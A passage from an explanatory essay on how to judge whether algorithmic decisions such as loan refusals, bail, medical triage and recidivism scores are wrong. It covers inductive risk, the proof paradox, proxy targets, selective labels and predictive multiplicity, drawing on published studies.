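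The 20% threshold counts only the bank's gains and losses. Suppose a repaid loan is also worth 1 to the borrower. Lending is then worthwhile for the two together as long as $2(1-p)$ exceeds $4p$, which raises the threshold to 33%, and the applicant at 24% gets the loan. If the borrower also loses 4 in a default, perhaps through a repossession and a ruined credit record, the threshold goes back to 20%. Philosophers of science call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence "inductive risk". Freiesleben and colleagues follow the philosopher Heather Douglas in treating the level of this risk as an ethical choice. Their definitions take the bank's choice as given, so an applicant can agree that a refusal was correct on the evidence and still argue that the threshold is too low.

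New facts can change which decision is correct on the evidence. If the bank learned that the applicant missed payments while in hospital, the probability might fall from 24% to 15%. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, under which people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that extra features never increase the expected number of decisions that are wrong in outcome. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but not for the bank's 20%.

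If a bank gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, it can profitably approve 200 applicants who all have a 15% chance of default on the recorded features. Thirty default, and the bank earns 170 − 120 = 50. If a new feature then splits the applicants into 100 people at 5% and 100 at 25%, the bank approves only the first group. Five of them default, and 75 of the people it refuses would have repaid. Its wrong decisions rise from 30 to 80, but its earnings rise to 95 − 20 = 75. Free information can't lower the expected earnings of a bank that uses it properly, but it can easily lead the bank to refuse more good borrowers.

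### Whether one person has a true probability

The definition of "correct on the evidence" assumes there is a true probability to compare the estimate with. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that every probability depends on a prediction method, including a choice of which facts to keep and a way of turning them into a number. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Other doctors might have grouped women differently and given her another figure.

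The refused applicant might likewise be both a low earner with missed payments, a group in which 24% default, and a nurse with ten years in the same job, a group in which 12% do. Both figures could be accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues' definition allows for this by tying the probability to a chosen set of features, so a decision is correct only relative to particular evidence. With 20 features, perhaps no past borrower had exactly this applicant's record. The "true" probability is then an idealisation, because nobody can count how many such people default.

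Höltgen thinks probabilities are useful because they predict totals. A lender with calibrated predictions knows how many borrowers will default, but not which ones. Höltgen proves that choosing the option with the best expected result produces the best total over a set of decisions, if the predictions are calibrated separately for each amount at stake.

Predictions can be calibrated overall and still give the wrong expected earnings. Suppose a bank makes 50 small loans, each of which earns 1 if repaid and loses 4 if the borrower defaults, and 50 large loans, each of which earns 10 or loses 40. It predicts that every borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, so it expects to earn 275. Exactly 10 of the 100 borrowers default, as predicted, but all 10 have large loans. The bank earns 50 from the small loans and breaks even on the large ones, so it earns 50 in total.

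The case for refusing at 24% therefore depends on considering many loans together. The bank would lose about 20 over 100 such loans, but on this one it would either gain 1 or lose 4.

### Judging with hindsight

If the bank lends to people with a 5% chance of default, about one in twenty will default however carefully it chooses them, so a single default doesn't show that the loan was a bad decision. Judging by outcomes alone would also mean praising a loan officer who lent to someone with a 60% chance of default and happened to get the money back. Ross makes a similar point about courts in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*. If many convincing eyewitnesses agree and no evidence contradicts them, a court should arguably accept what they say, even if they all later turn out to be mistaken.

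Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a loan applicant whose whole record suggests they will default, but who later wins the lottery and repays. Only Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle in the universe, could have made the right decision for the right reason. It would be unfair to criticise a bank for lacking that knowledge.

Judging a decision by what the decision maker knew excuses people who deliberately avoided finding out more. For many people, the Robodebt software had only a yearly income total, but the government could have obtained their payslips. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a court's evidence should be reasonably complete, meaning it should include whatever a conscientious investigation would have found. By that standard, a decision can be faulty even if it follows from the file, because the file should have contained more. How much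 more presumably depends on the stakes. A bank needn't investigate much before refusing someone a €500 overdraft, but a government should before demanding thousands from people on benefits.

It also matters whether the fact being judged exists when the decision is made. A student accused of cheating in last week's exam either cheated or didn't, and old drafts or a document's version history may show which, so someone could in principle discover a false accusation at the time. Many wrong loan refusals can't be discovered when they are made, because whether the applicant would default may depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as an accident next spring. For loans, hindsight is more useful for judging the model than a single decision, since the outcomes of many loans show whether the model's probabilities were calibrated.

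### Whether a high probability is enough

In an example by L. Jonathan Cohen that is well known in the philosophy of law, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The other 501 are gatecrashers, so the probability that any given spectator is one is 50.1%. Civil courts ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers could apparently win against any spectator they sued. They could even win against all 1,000, although everyone knows that 499 of them paid.

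Most people find this unacceptable, and a higher probability doesn't seem to remove the difficulty. In another of Ross's examples, 100 people leave a shop with televisions during a riot, and only one of them has paid. The police stop Joel, who is carrying one of the televisions and says he bought it. There is a 99% chance he is lying, but many people would hesitate to convict him on that basis, even though courts convict people on the word of witnesses who are less than 99% reliable.

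Some theorists respond that courts should accept the statistics, because witnesses often misremember and relying on good statistics instead should reduce mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few have defended this view. The rodeo case gives it little support, since holding everyone liable would be wrong 499 times and holding no one liable would be wrong 501 times. The argument is much stronger in Joel's case, where convicting everyone with a television would be wrong once and acquitting everyone would be wrong 99 times.

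Others say the evidence is too thin. This would explain why a court might reject a claim when the claimant failed to investigate, but it doesn't explain the rodeo case, where there is no more evidence to find.

A more promising answer is that the evidence isn't sensitive to the truth. The organisers' headcount would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher connect this to incentives, because someone who will be liable either way has little reason to pay. Ross replies that people could respond by getting proof of purchase. A strict requirement of sensitivity would also rule out every false verdict, including the one based on many convincing eyewitnesses, because no false verdict is sensitive to the truth.

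Martin Smith's answer depends on whether a wrong verdict would need explaining. If a witness says that a man climbed the fence and he didn't, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or bad light. If a spectator picked at random turns out to have paid, there is nothing to explain, because 499 people did. Smith therefore thinks that statistics alone don't justify a verdict. But his view also rules out convictions based only on a DNA match, even if the chance of a coincidental match is one in ten million, because coincidences sometimes happen without any special cause.

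Other answers are moral. Buchak and Littlejohn argue that blaming someone requires believing that they did it, and that a person can be 99% confident without believing it. Wasserman thinks that relying on bare statistics ignores a defendant's capacity to behave differently from the people around him. These views fit criminal trials better than civil ones, where courts often assign costs without much blame. Courts sometimes accept statistics when victims would otherwise have no chance of winning. British courts have held employers responsible for asbestos-related disease based on evidence about risk, because nobody could show which period of exposure caused it.

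A loan refusal seems easier to defend than a verdict against a spectator, because the bank doesn't accuse the applicant of anything and no better kind of evidence is available. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) distinguishes predictive evidence from diagnostic evidence. Roughly, predictive evidence is something that makes an act more likely, such as a person's background, and diagnostic evidence is a trace that the act left behind, such as a fingerprint. All evidence about a future default is predictive. But software that flags cheating or benefit fraud is used to detect past acts, so an institution can look for traces before acting on a flag. If 95% of the students whom a program flags have cheated, the school still has no better evidence against any one of them than the police have against Joel. The incentive argument also applies to loans to some extent. A person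 can improve a score based on missed payments by paying on time, but good conduct makes no difference to a score based on an address.

### Treating people as individuals

The rodeo example suggests a broader complaint, that statistical decisions judge people by the groups they belong to. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) notes that if this were always wrong, algorithmic decisions would be wrong by design, because a fixed model gives the same answer to any two people with the same features. The paper also points out that treating someone as a smoker doesn't seem discriminatory in the way that treating someone as a member of a race does. This suggests the objection applies to some groups rather than to all generalisation.

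Barocas and colleagues describe a very skilled driver who has to pay more to insure a red sports car because such cars have more accidents. The insurer could also consider the driver's record, but that would only put the driver in a smaller group. Even ordinary evidence sorts people into groups to some extent. A witness who describes a tall man with a scar places the suspect among tall men with scars.

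When the stakes are high, people can ask for more attention to their own circumstances. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that good average accuracy doesn't settle whether a rule suits a particular person. The paper would require decision makers who might cause significant harm to show that they had paid enough attention to individual circumstances, harm and uncertainty. Eric Loomis, whose judge cited a COMPAS score, argued in court that he had a right to an individualised sentence. The paper objects to answering him with accuracy figures, because they are averages over many defendants and he was asking about his own case.

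### What accuracy leaves out

A decision can be accurate and still be made on bad grounds. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a test of Retorio, a tool that analyses videos of job candidates. The same video got a much higher score when someone digitally added a bookshelf in the background. If the tool recommended a candidate because of the bookshelf and the candidate turned out to be excellent, the recommendation would be correct in outcome, but the employer would have had no good reason to follow it. A factor's relevance also depends on more than how well it predicts the outcome. An applicant's neighbourhood may predict loan default quite well, but many people would still object to a bank that refused someone a loan because of their neighbours.

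A fair procedure, with written criteria and a chance to challenge the result, matters separately from the grounds for the decision. If a clerk rejects an application without opening the file, the applicant has a legitimate complaint, even if a careful reading would have led to the same answer.

People also expect an institution to treat like cases alike. Any threshold makes this expectation hard to meet, because the bank approves one applicant at 19.9% and refuses an almost identical one at 20.1%. Some sharp lines are justified, such as when a lender described by Freiesleben and colleagues approves an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old because they differ in legal capacity. The bank's only reason for treating its two applicants differently is that it had to draw the line somewhere.

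Software with fixed rules treats identical records the same way, but two people with identical records may still differ. In the American care assessment described earlier, the amputee had the same entry for foot problems as someone with healthy feet. A rule can also be applied consistently when there is no reason for it. Drawing on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, Barocas and colleagues distinguish between applying rules haphazardly and applying rules that have no sensible basis. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes does only the second.

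Other standards depend on the setting. Some housing authorities in the United States give veterans priority over households that are struggling more with their rent. This looks like a mistake if the aim is to help those in greatest need, but it may be correct if the aim is partly to reward service. The authorities rarely say which they intend, and more accurate predictions wouldn't help an official choose between these aims.

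Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that a decision should meet a higher standard when a government makes it, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Holding someone in jail before trial meets all four conditions. A private loan meets fewer, since an applicant can usually try another lender. But trying another lender may help less than it seems if most lenders use the same credit score.

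*Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) proposes that, in every setting, an action is permissible only if it follows from principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. A good borrower who was refused under a 20% threshold might still endorse the threshold if the alternative was much higher interest for everyone. It is harder to imagine anyone endorsing a principle that lets the bookshelf affect the decision.

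### Whether prediction is a fit basis at all

All of this assumes that the institution should be making predictions about people at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts that question first, because legitimacy concerns whether a system should have power over people, while fairness concerns how it should use that power.

Wang and colleagues call a system "predictive optimization" if it uses machine learning to predict a person's future and decides about the person on that basis. The bank's model is an example, but Robodebt isn't, because it didn't use machine learning or predict anything. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and gives a licence to anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. The state expects fewer accidents and more young drivers. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so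 families move to richer areas to improve their children's chances of getting a licence. Teenagers who get one believe they are safe and drive less carefully, and those who are refused can't find out why. Even if each refusal were correct on the evidence, the scheme would still be a bad way to license drivers.

They make seven objections to such systems, and several bear directly on whether a decision can be correct:

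- **Predicting an outcome doesn't show what to do about it.** Defenders of prediction compare many decisions to taking an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. But a high bail payment can make reoffending more likely, and the terms of a loan can affect whether the borrower repays it.
- **The target may differ from the goal.** Courts want to know about future crime, but the data record arrests, so a decision can be right about the arrest and wrong about the crime.
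- **The training data may come from elsewhere.** In some places that use one American pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so courts there detain too many people.
- **Social outcomes are hard to predict.** A formula with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS.

The other three concern unequal performance between groups, the difficulty of contesting decisions, and people who change their behaviour to get a better score.

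The umbrella comparison matters for the bank because the 24% probability depends on the loan as well as the applicant. With a smaller loan or a lower interest rate, the probability might be 17%, and the bank should lend. Refusing can therefore be better than granting the loan as requested and still be a poor decision, because the bank never considered offering different terms.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems, and studied eight especially consequential ones. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in each of the eight. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until their developers answer the objections.

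The evidence is weaker for lending than this suggests. For the online lender Upstart, they found concrete evidence for only one objection, the limits to prediction, and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other six. They attribute such gaps largely to companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but the evidence is still missing. Their argument also relies on systems failing to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise, so a bank that promised only to do slightly better than its old scorecard would be harder to fault.

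They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They suggest a partial lottery as one alternative, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This seems sensible for university places or research grants, where nobody can reliably rank the good applicants. It would be a strange way to set bail. A bank that lent by lottery would still need a minimum standard, which for most lenders means estimating who will repay.

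### Standards for one decision and standards for a system

Some of these standards can show that a particular decision was wrong. Others apply only to a large number of decisions.

| Standard | What it can judge | What someone needs in order to apply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in outcome | One decision | The fact about this person |
| Correct on the evidence | One decision | This person's correct record, and a probability based on many other people |
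| Relevant grounds | One decision | A faithful explanation |
| Fair procedure | One decision | A record of how the institution handled the case |
| Norms of the setting | One decision | The institution's purpose, and this person's needs or merits |
| Like cases treated alike | Two or more decisions | A similar case with a different result |
| Calibration | A system | Many known outcomes |
| Equal error rates between groups | A system | Many known outcomes from each group |
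| Prediction as a fit basis | A system | Its goals, its effects and the alternatives |

Equal error rates are the most common source of confusion, because a single refusal has no error rate. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and each applicant has either a 10% or a 24% probability of defaulting. The probability is 24% for 200 applicants in group A and 600 in group B. The bank's model is perfectly calibrated, and the bank refuses everyone whose probability is 24%.

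| | Refused, would have repaid | Approved, will repay | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 152 | 720 | 17% |
| Group B | 456 | 360 | 56% |

Among people who would repay, the bank refuses those in group B more than three times as often as those in group A. Yet all 2,000 decisions are correct on the evidence. Wang and colleagues explain that a calibrated system can't guarantee equal false positive rates when the groups have different default rates. The bank could narrow the gap by raising the threshold for group B, but then it would approve some people with a 24% chance of default and refuse others with the same chance because they belong to group A.

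A refused member of group B can't show from the 56% alone that the bank misjudged her, but the figure may lead someone to discover that the bank did. If the model overestimates default in group B, many of the group's refusals are wrong on the evidence, possibly including hers. If the group's higher default rate comes from past exclusion from good jobs, there may be a strong case for changing the policy even if the estimates are accurate.

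Narayanan regards such measures as diagnostics at best. They can reveal that a system is discriminatory, but institutions shouldn't treat them as targets. He also warns that equal error rates don't make a system just. If COMPAS had made mistakes about Black and white defendants at exactly the same rate, courts that used it to decide whom to detain before trial would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed.

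## When the right answer is unknown or equally good models disagree

To check whether refusing a loan was right, someone has to know either whether the applicant would have repaid or the true probability of default for people with the same record. The bank knows neither when it refuses the applicant, and it often can't find out by waiting.

### Measuring one thing in place of another

Many of the things institutions care about don't appear in any database, so developers train models on a proxy, a measurable substitute. American hospitals, for example, used a commercial program to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

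*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically flagged everyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The program didn't use race as a feature.

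The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against the bills would have revealed nothing wrong. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a separate measure of need. They estimated that if the hospital had applied the same standard of sickness to both groups, the Black share of flagged patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

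The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since a condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness, so the true gap may have been larger. Laboratory results supported the finding, since Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure at the same score.

When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the program's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Cost was the wrong target here because the hospital wanted to find the people who most needed help, but it can be the right one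 for an insurer planning its budget.

Institutions can avoid some proxies with enough work. Programs such as COMPAS are trained on records of re-arrest, although an arrest isn't a conviction and police arrest members of some groups more often than others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to predict whether a released person will enter prison to serve a new sentence within five years. This outcome is also hard to establish, because people sometimes return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into an algorithm and revised it until its results matched those of researchers at the justice department. This gave them 17,542 labelled releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained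 on.

### Outcomes that exist for only some people

Even with a good target, a bank learns the outcome only for people who received a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem (a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict).

Suppose 100 applicants have a low income and missed payments, and a loan officer approves the 40 who bring a convincing letter from an employer. Four of them default. The database doesn't include the letters, so a model trained on these loans predicts a 10% chance of default for everyone with that record. If 18 of the 60 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group is 22%. If the bank's limit is 20%, the model would approve people the bank should refuse, and a test on past loans wouldn't reveal the mistake.

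*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) deals with the same problem in a study of bail in New York City. Judges there decided whether arrested people would wait for trial in jail or at home, and by law they could consider only the risk that someone would fail to appear in court. People in jail can't fail to appear, so the data contain outcomes only for the people judges released. Judges can also see things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court.

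The study took advantage of two facts. Judges received broadly similar cases, more or less at random, and some released many more people than others. In simplified form, the comparison works like this:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 people, and the court records show which of the 90 failed to appear.
2. The model picks the 10 riskiest of those 90 to jail, which leaves 80.
3. The researchers compare failures among these 80 with failures among 80 people whom a stricter judge released from a similar group of 100.

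If fewer of the model's 80 failed to appear, the model was better than the stricter judge at choosing the extra people to jail. This test doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done, and the model did better on it than the stricter judges. Judges had also released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear.

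The study's headline estimates rest on a stronger assumption, that the people judges jailed would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In a simulation, the model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues needed the assumption because both results involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed. If judges had good reasons for jailing them that the data don't show, like the missing letters in the loan example, the true gains would be smaller. The comparison between lenient and strict judges makes a large error of this kind less likely, but it doesn't cover people whom even lenient judges jailed.

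A bank could solve this more directly by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. With the stakes used earlier, lending to 100 people who each have a 24% chance of default would cost the bank about 20 units, which may be reasonable for better data. Courts would find a similar experiment much harder to justify, and in some parts of medicine it would be unthinkable.

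### Answers that nobody can know

Experimental lending would teach the bank about future applicants, but it couldn't show what would have happened if the bank had approved someone it refused last year. This matters most when a decision removes any chance of finding out. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines decisions about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors see no hope of recovery, families often agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can know whether they would have woken up.

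This was true of 1,650 of the 2,676 patients in the study. To train a model, developers have to leave these patients out or fill in the missing answers. Schoeffer and colleagues compared ten ways of doing so. Some used only hospital records, while others used estimates from a panel of 38 leading specialists, three of whom assessed each case. For five of the ten, the table shows the share of these 1,650 patients to whom the resulting model gave at most a 1% chance of recovery. Doctors often use that threshold when deciding whether to withdraw treatment.

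| How the model's developers handle the missing answers | What they have to assume | Patients at or below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave these patients out | They resemble the patients with known outcomes | 30.1% |
| Assume none would have recovered | Every withdrawal was right | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | The measure of similarity captures what matters for recovery | 23.4% |
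| Use all three specialists' estimates | Each estimate deserves equal weight | 6.7% |
| Use the most hopeful estimate | The most hopeful specialist is right | 0.6% |

The usual test of a model, checking its predictions against known outcomes, didn't help here because all ten models did almost equally well. Given one patient who recovered and one who didn't, each model scored the recovered patient higher about 92% or 93% of the time. But for 323 (19.6%) of the patients with unknowable outcomes, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. One patient's chance was over 70% according to the model that used the most hopeful specialist, and under 5% according to the model that copied similar patients. For another patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

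But the ten methods don't seem equally defensible. One pair alone, the model that assumed every withdrawal was right and the model that copied similar patients, disagreed this sharply for 203 people. It is hard to believe that every withdrawal was right, since some of the specialists thought that patients who died had a substantial chance of recovery. Assuming so also risks a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the model learns to recommend withdrawal wherever doctors used to choose it. The model that used all three specialists' estimates and a similar one that used their average never disagreed this sharply. A hospital with a panel of specialists could therefore rule out some of the more extreme predictions, but few hospitals have one, and specialists who agree can still be wrong.

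Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers report how they filled in missing answers and how much the predictions change under other methods. They also suggest predicting something that people can check, such as how specialists judged similar patients. Such a prediction would be useful to a doctor, but it wouldn't answer the family's question of whether this patient will wake up.

### How equally good models arise

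Even with a sound target and complete outcomes, a bank may find that several models are equally good overall but disagree about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In the earlier example, the bank's model was wrong about 180 of 1,000 loan applicants. Another model could also make 180 mistakes. The two would agree about everyone if they were wrong about the same people, but they would disagree about 360 applicants if their mistakes didn't overlap at all.

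*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, traces these differences to developers' choices. Some choices are intentional, such as picking a simpler model so that staff can read it. Others follow convention, such as using popular settings without testing whether they suit the task. Still others are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights of a neural network. Most real choices are a mixture of the three.

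Chance variation in the data can have the same effect, even if the developers' choices don't change. Suppose the true chance of default for borrowers with the refused applicant's record is 24%, and the bank has data on 100 of them. On average, 24 would default, but there could easily be 19 or 29 defaults by chance. If the bank used the observed share as its estimate, it would get 20% or less about one time in five, and would then approve the applicant.

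George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, measure this effect by asking how much a person's estimate would vary if history ran again. They call the answer "regret":

$$R(x)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f_{D'}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $D'$ contains the same past borrowers with freshly drawn outcomes, and $f_{D'}(x)$ is the estimate for person $x$ from a model trained on $D'$. In the example, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Regret tends to be larger for people with unusual records, because the estimate varies more when the data contain fewer similar cases.

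Since nobody can observe the other outcomes that could have occurred, George and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as true, use them to draw new outcomes, retrain the model and repeat. The result depends heavily on the first model. If that model gives everyone a probability of exactly 0 or 1, every draw produces the same outcomes and the method finds no regret.

### A lower bound on the chance of error

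*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* shows how to use disagreement between models to calculate a minimum chance of error. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, all equally well supported by the data and by what its staff know about lending. For one applicant, 65 models refuse the loan and 35 approve it. Only one of these decisions can be correct on the evidence, so either 35 or 65 of the models are wrong. A model drawn at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

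In general, if $\hat d(x)$ is the decision of a randomly drawn model, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, and $d(x)$ is the decision that is correct on the evidence, then

$$\Pr\bigl(\hat d(x)\neq d(x)\bigr)\ \ge\ \min\bigl\{\Pr(\hat d(x)=1),\ \Pr(\hat d(x)=0)\bigr\}$$

The bound can never exceed 50%, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The applicant's record contains no errors.
- There is a true probability of default for people with that record, and the threshold is fixed, so exactly one decision is correct on the evidence.
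- The bank's model is effectively a random draw from the process, and the bank has no good reason to think it better than the others.

For the bound to apply to the bank's whole training process, the 100 models must also be a fair sample of what that process can produce. Even if they are, sampling error means the true share of approving models could be anywhere from about 26% to 44%.

Small differences in test results are often noise, so a bank that follows the normal practice of testing several models and using the best one may still be choosing partly at random. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found that medical-imaging models with the best results on one set of test images often did worse than their rivals on another.

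If refusal is correct on the evidence, all 65 refusing models are right about the applicant and only the 35 that would have approved are wrong. The bound therefore doesn't mean that this particular refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. A refused applicant can fairly say that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of model, but they would need further evidence to show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues treat multiplicity as grounds for overturning a decision, but it seems safer to treat it as a strong reason to look at the case again.

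Agreement between models doesn't show that a decision is right either. If all 100 models produce a refusal, the bound is zero, but they may share a flaw. For example, 100 models that predict health-care costs could agree perfectly and still fail to identify the same sick patients.

It also matters why the models disagree. If their estimates all lie between 18% and 22%, the data show the applicant's risk quite precisely, but that risk is close to the threshold. The bank can then expect to gain or lose only about 0.1 units on the loan, so it has little at stake, although the decision still matters to the applicant. If the estimates range from 5% to 60%, the models have learned very little about people like this applicant, and the bank would benefit from more information before it decides.

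### How much models disagree in practice

Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models to classify medical images. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which at least one of the 50 disagreed with the rest ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models.

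Those figures count an image even if only one model dissents, in which case the lower bound on error is just 2%. Some of the models also may not have been equally good. The breast-ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so models whose accuracy differed by many percentage points could still count as statistically indistinguishable. A second test compared the models image by image and distinguished many of them from the best one. For one network design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other models remained indistinguishable from the best.

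In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose reporting a "conflict ratio" for each person, the share of models that disagree with the majority. In the loan example, it would be 35%. They also tested how many models it takes to find the people the models disagree about. On ProPublica's COMPAS data, 500 decision trees disagreed about 48% of people. An exhaustive search that produced over two million trees raised this only to 52%.

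A developer can also miss most of the disagreement by training every model on the same data. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which half the cases could not be classified better than by chance. When they trained 10,000 models on one sample, the models behaved similarly even on those cases. They found far more disagreement with only 200 models trained on different random subsets of the sample. However, they counted models as comparable if their accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best. A bank could reasonably reject the weaker ones, which would remove some of the disagreement.

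The Catalan study of reoffending found a milder problem. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring models whose training error was within one percentage point of that of the best model they had found, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same features.

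Singh and Castillo also worked out how bad the disagreement could have been. Agreement is lowest when the models' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people. For example, if three models are each wrong about a different third of the population, each is 67% accurate, but any two of them agree about only a third of people. For $K$ models with an average error rate $L$, let $\mu=KL$ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and let $\delta$ be the fractional part of $\mu$. Then

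$$\text{average agreement}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

For 78 models with an error rate of 35%, roughly that of the study's basic scoring models on the test group, the formula guarantees only 54% agreement. The observed agreement was much higher, at 91%, because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. This eases the concern that predictions are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Two models that are each wrong 35% of the time and agree 91% of the time are both wrong about roughly 30% of people.

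The result may not apply to other systems. All 78 models were short linear formulas, and Singh and Castillo allowed only models in which worse indicators could never lower a person's risk score. They also selected models with similar gaps in error rates between groups. These restrictions probably removed many of the models that would have disagreed. Singh and Castillo also didn't check whether an acceptable model outside the 78 would have changed a given person's result.

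### What to do when models disagree

One remedy is to let software decide only when several models agree and to send the rest of the cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten models that answered only if they were unanimous. This generally made the answers more accurate and more stable, but it left more cases undecided. It couldn't catch mistakes that all the models shared, which were common for chest X-rays. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly propose that developers give users a tool for finding high-conflict cases so that a person can review them. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer judges these hard cases better than the models do.

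More accurate models can also disagree less often. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network that was 4.4 percentage points more accurate on breast ultrasounds, the share of images on which all the models agreed rose by 12.8 points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement barely changed.

For decisions that punish people, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. They base this on the legal principle that courts should resolve doubt in favour of the accused. Compared with the basic scoring models, the rule reduced the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% and raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. In the test group, it wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people as likely to reoffend and failed to flag about 75 more reoffenders.

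Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, but the data may explain part of the increase. It takes five years to confirm that someone has stayed out of prison, so for people released between 2015 and 2018, the training data included only those who had already returned. This probably made the models too pessimistic, and always choosing the lowest score would partly correct for that. The rule would also work poorly for lending. A bank that approved every applicant accepted by at least one of 100 models would make many loans it expected to lose money on, and some of those borrowers would be worse off too.

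Disagreement between models isn't always harmful. Ganesh and colleagues point out that when many institutions rely on the same popular methods, their models tend to make the same mistakes, so the same people may be refused everywhere. If five lenders use different models of equal quality, an applicant misjudged by one lender's model still has a reasonable chance with the others. Forcing all five to use the same model would make their decisions more consistent but remove that chance.

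## Whether AI makes fewer errors than people

Models that disagree with each other about many applicants may still make fewer mistakes than the loan officers they replace. Companies and officials often say that AI reduces human error. Whether it does depends on the task and on how people count errors.

### What the claim has to specify

Suppose 10,000 people take a medical test, 100 of them are ill, and a vendor compares its system with the doctors who currently read the results.

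| | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 20 | 500 | 520 | 900 |
| System | 35 | 300 | 335 | 1,000 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise 36% fewer errors, but as with the bank's loans, a simple total hides how much worse some errors are than others. The system raises 200 fewer false alarms than the doctors but misses 15 more ill people. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctors' errors are equivalent to 20 × 20 + 500 = 900 false alarms and the system's to 35 × 20 + 300 = 1,000. The system is better only if a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm (200 ÷ 15 ≈ 13.3).

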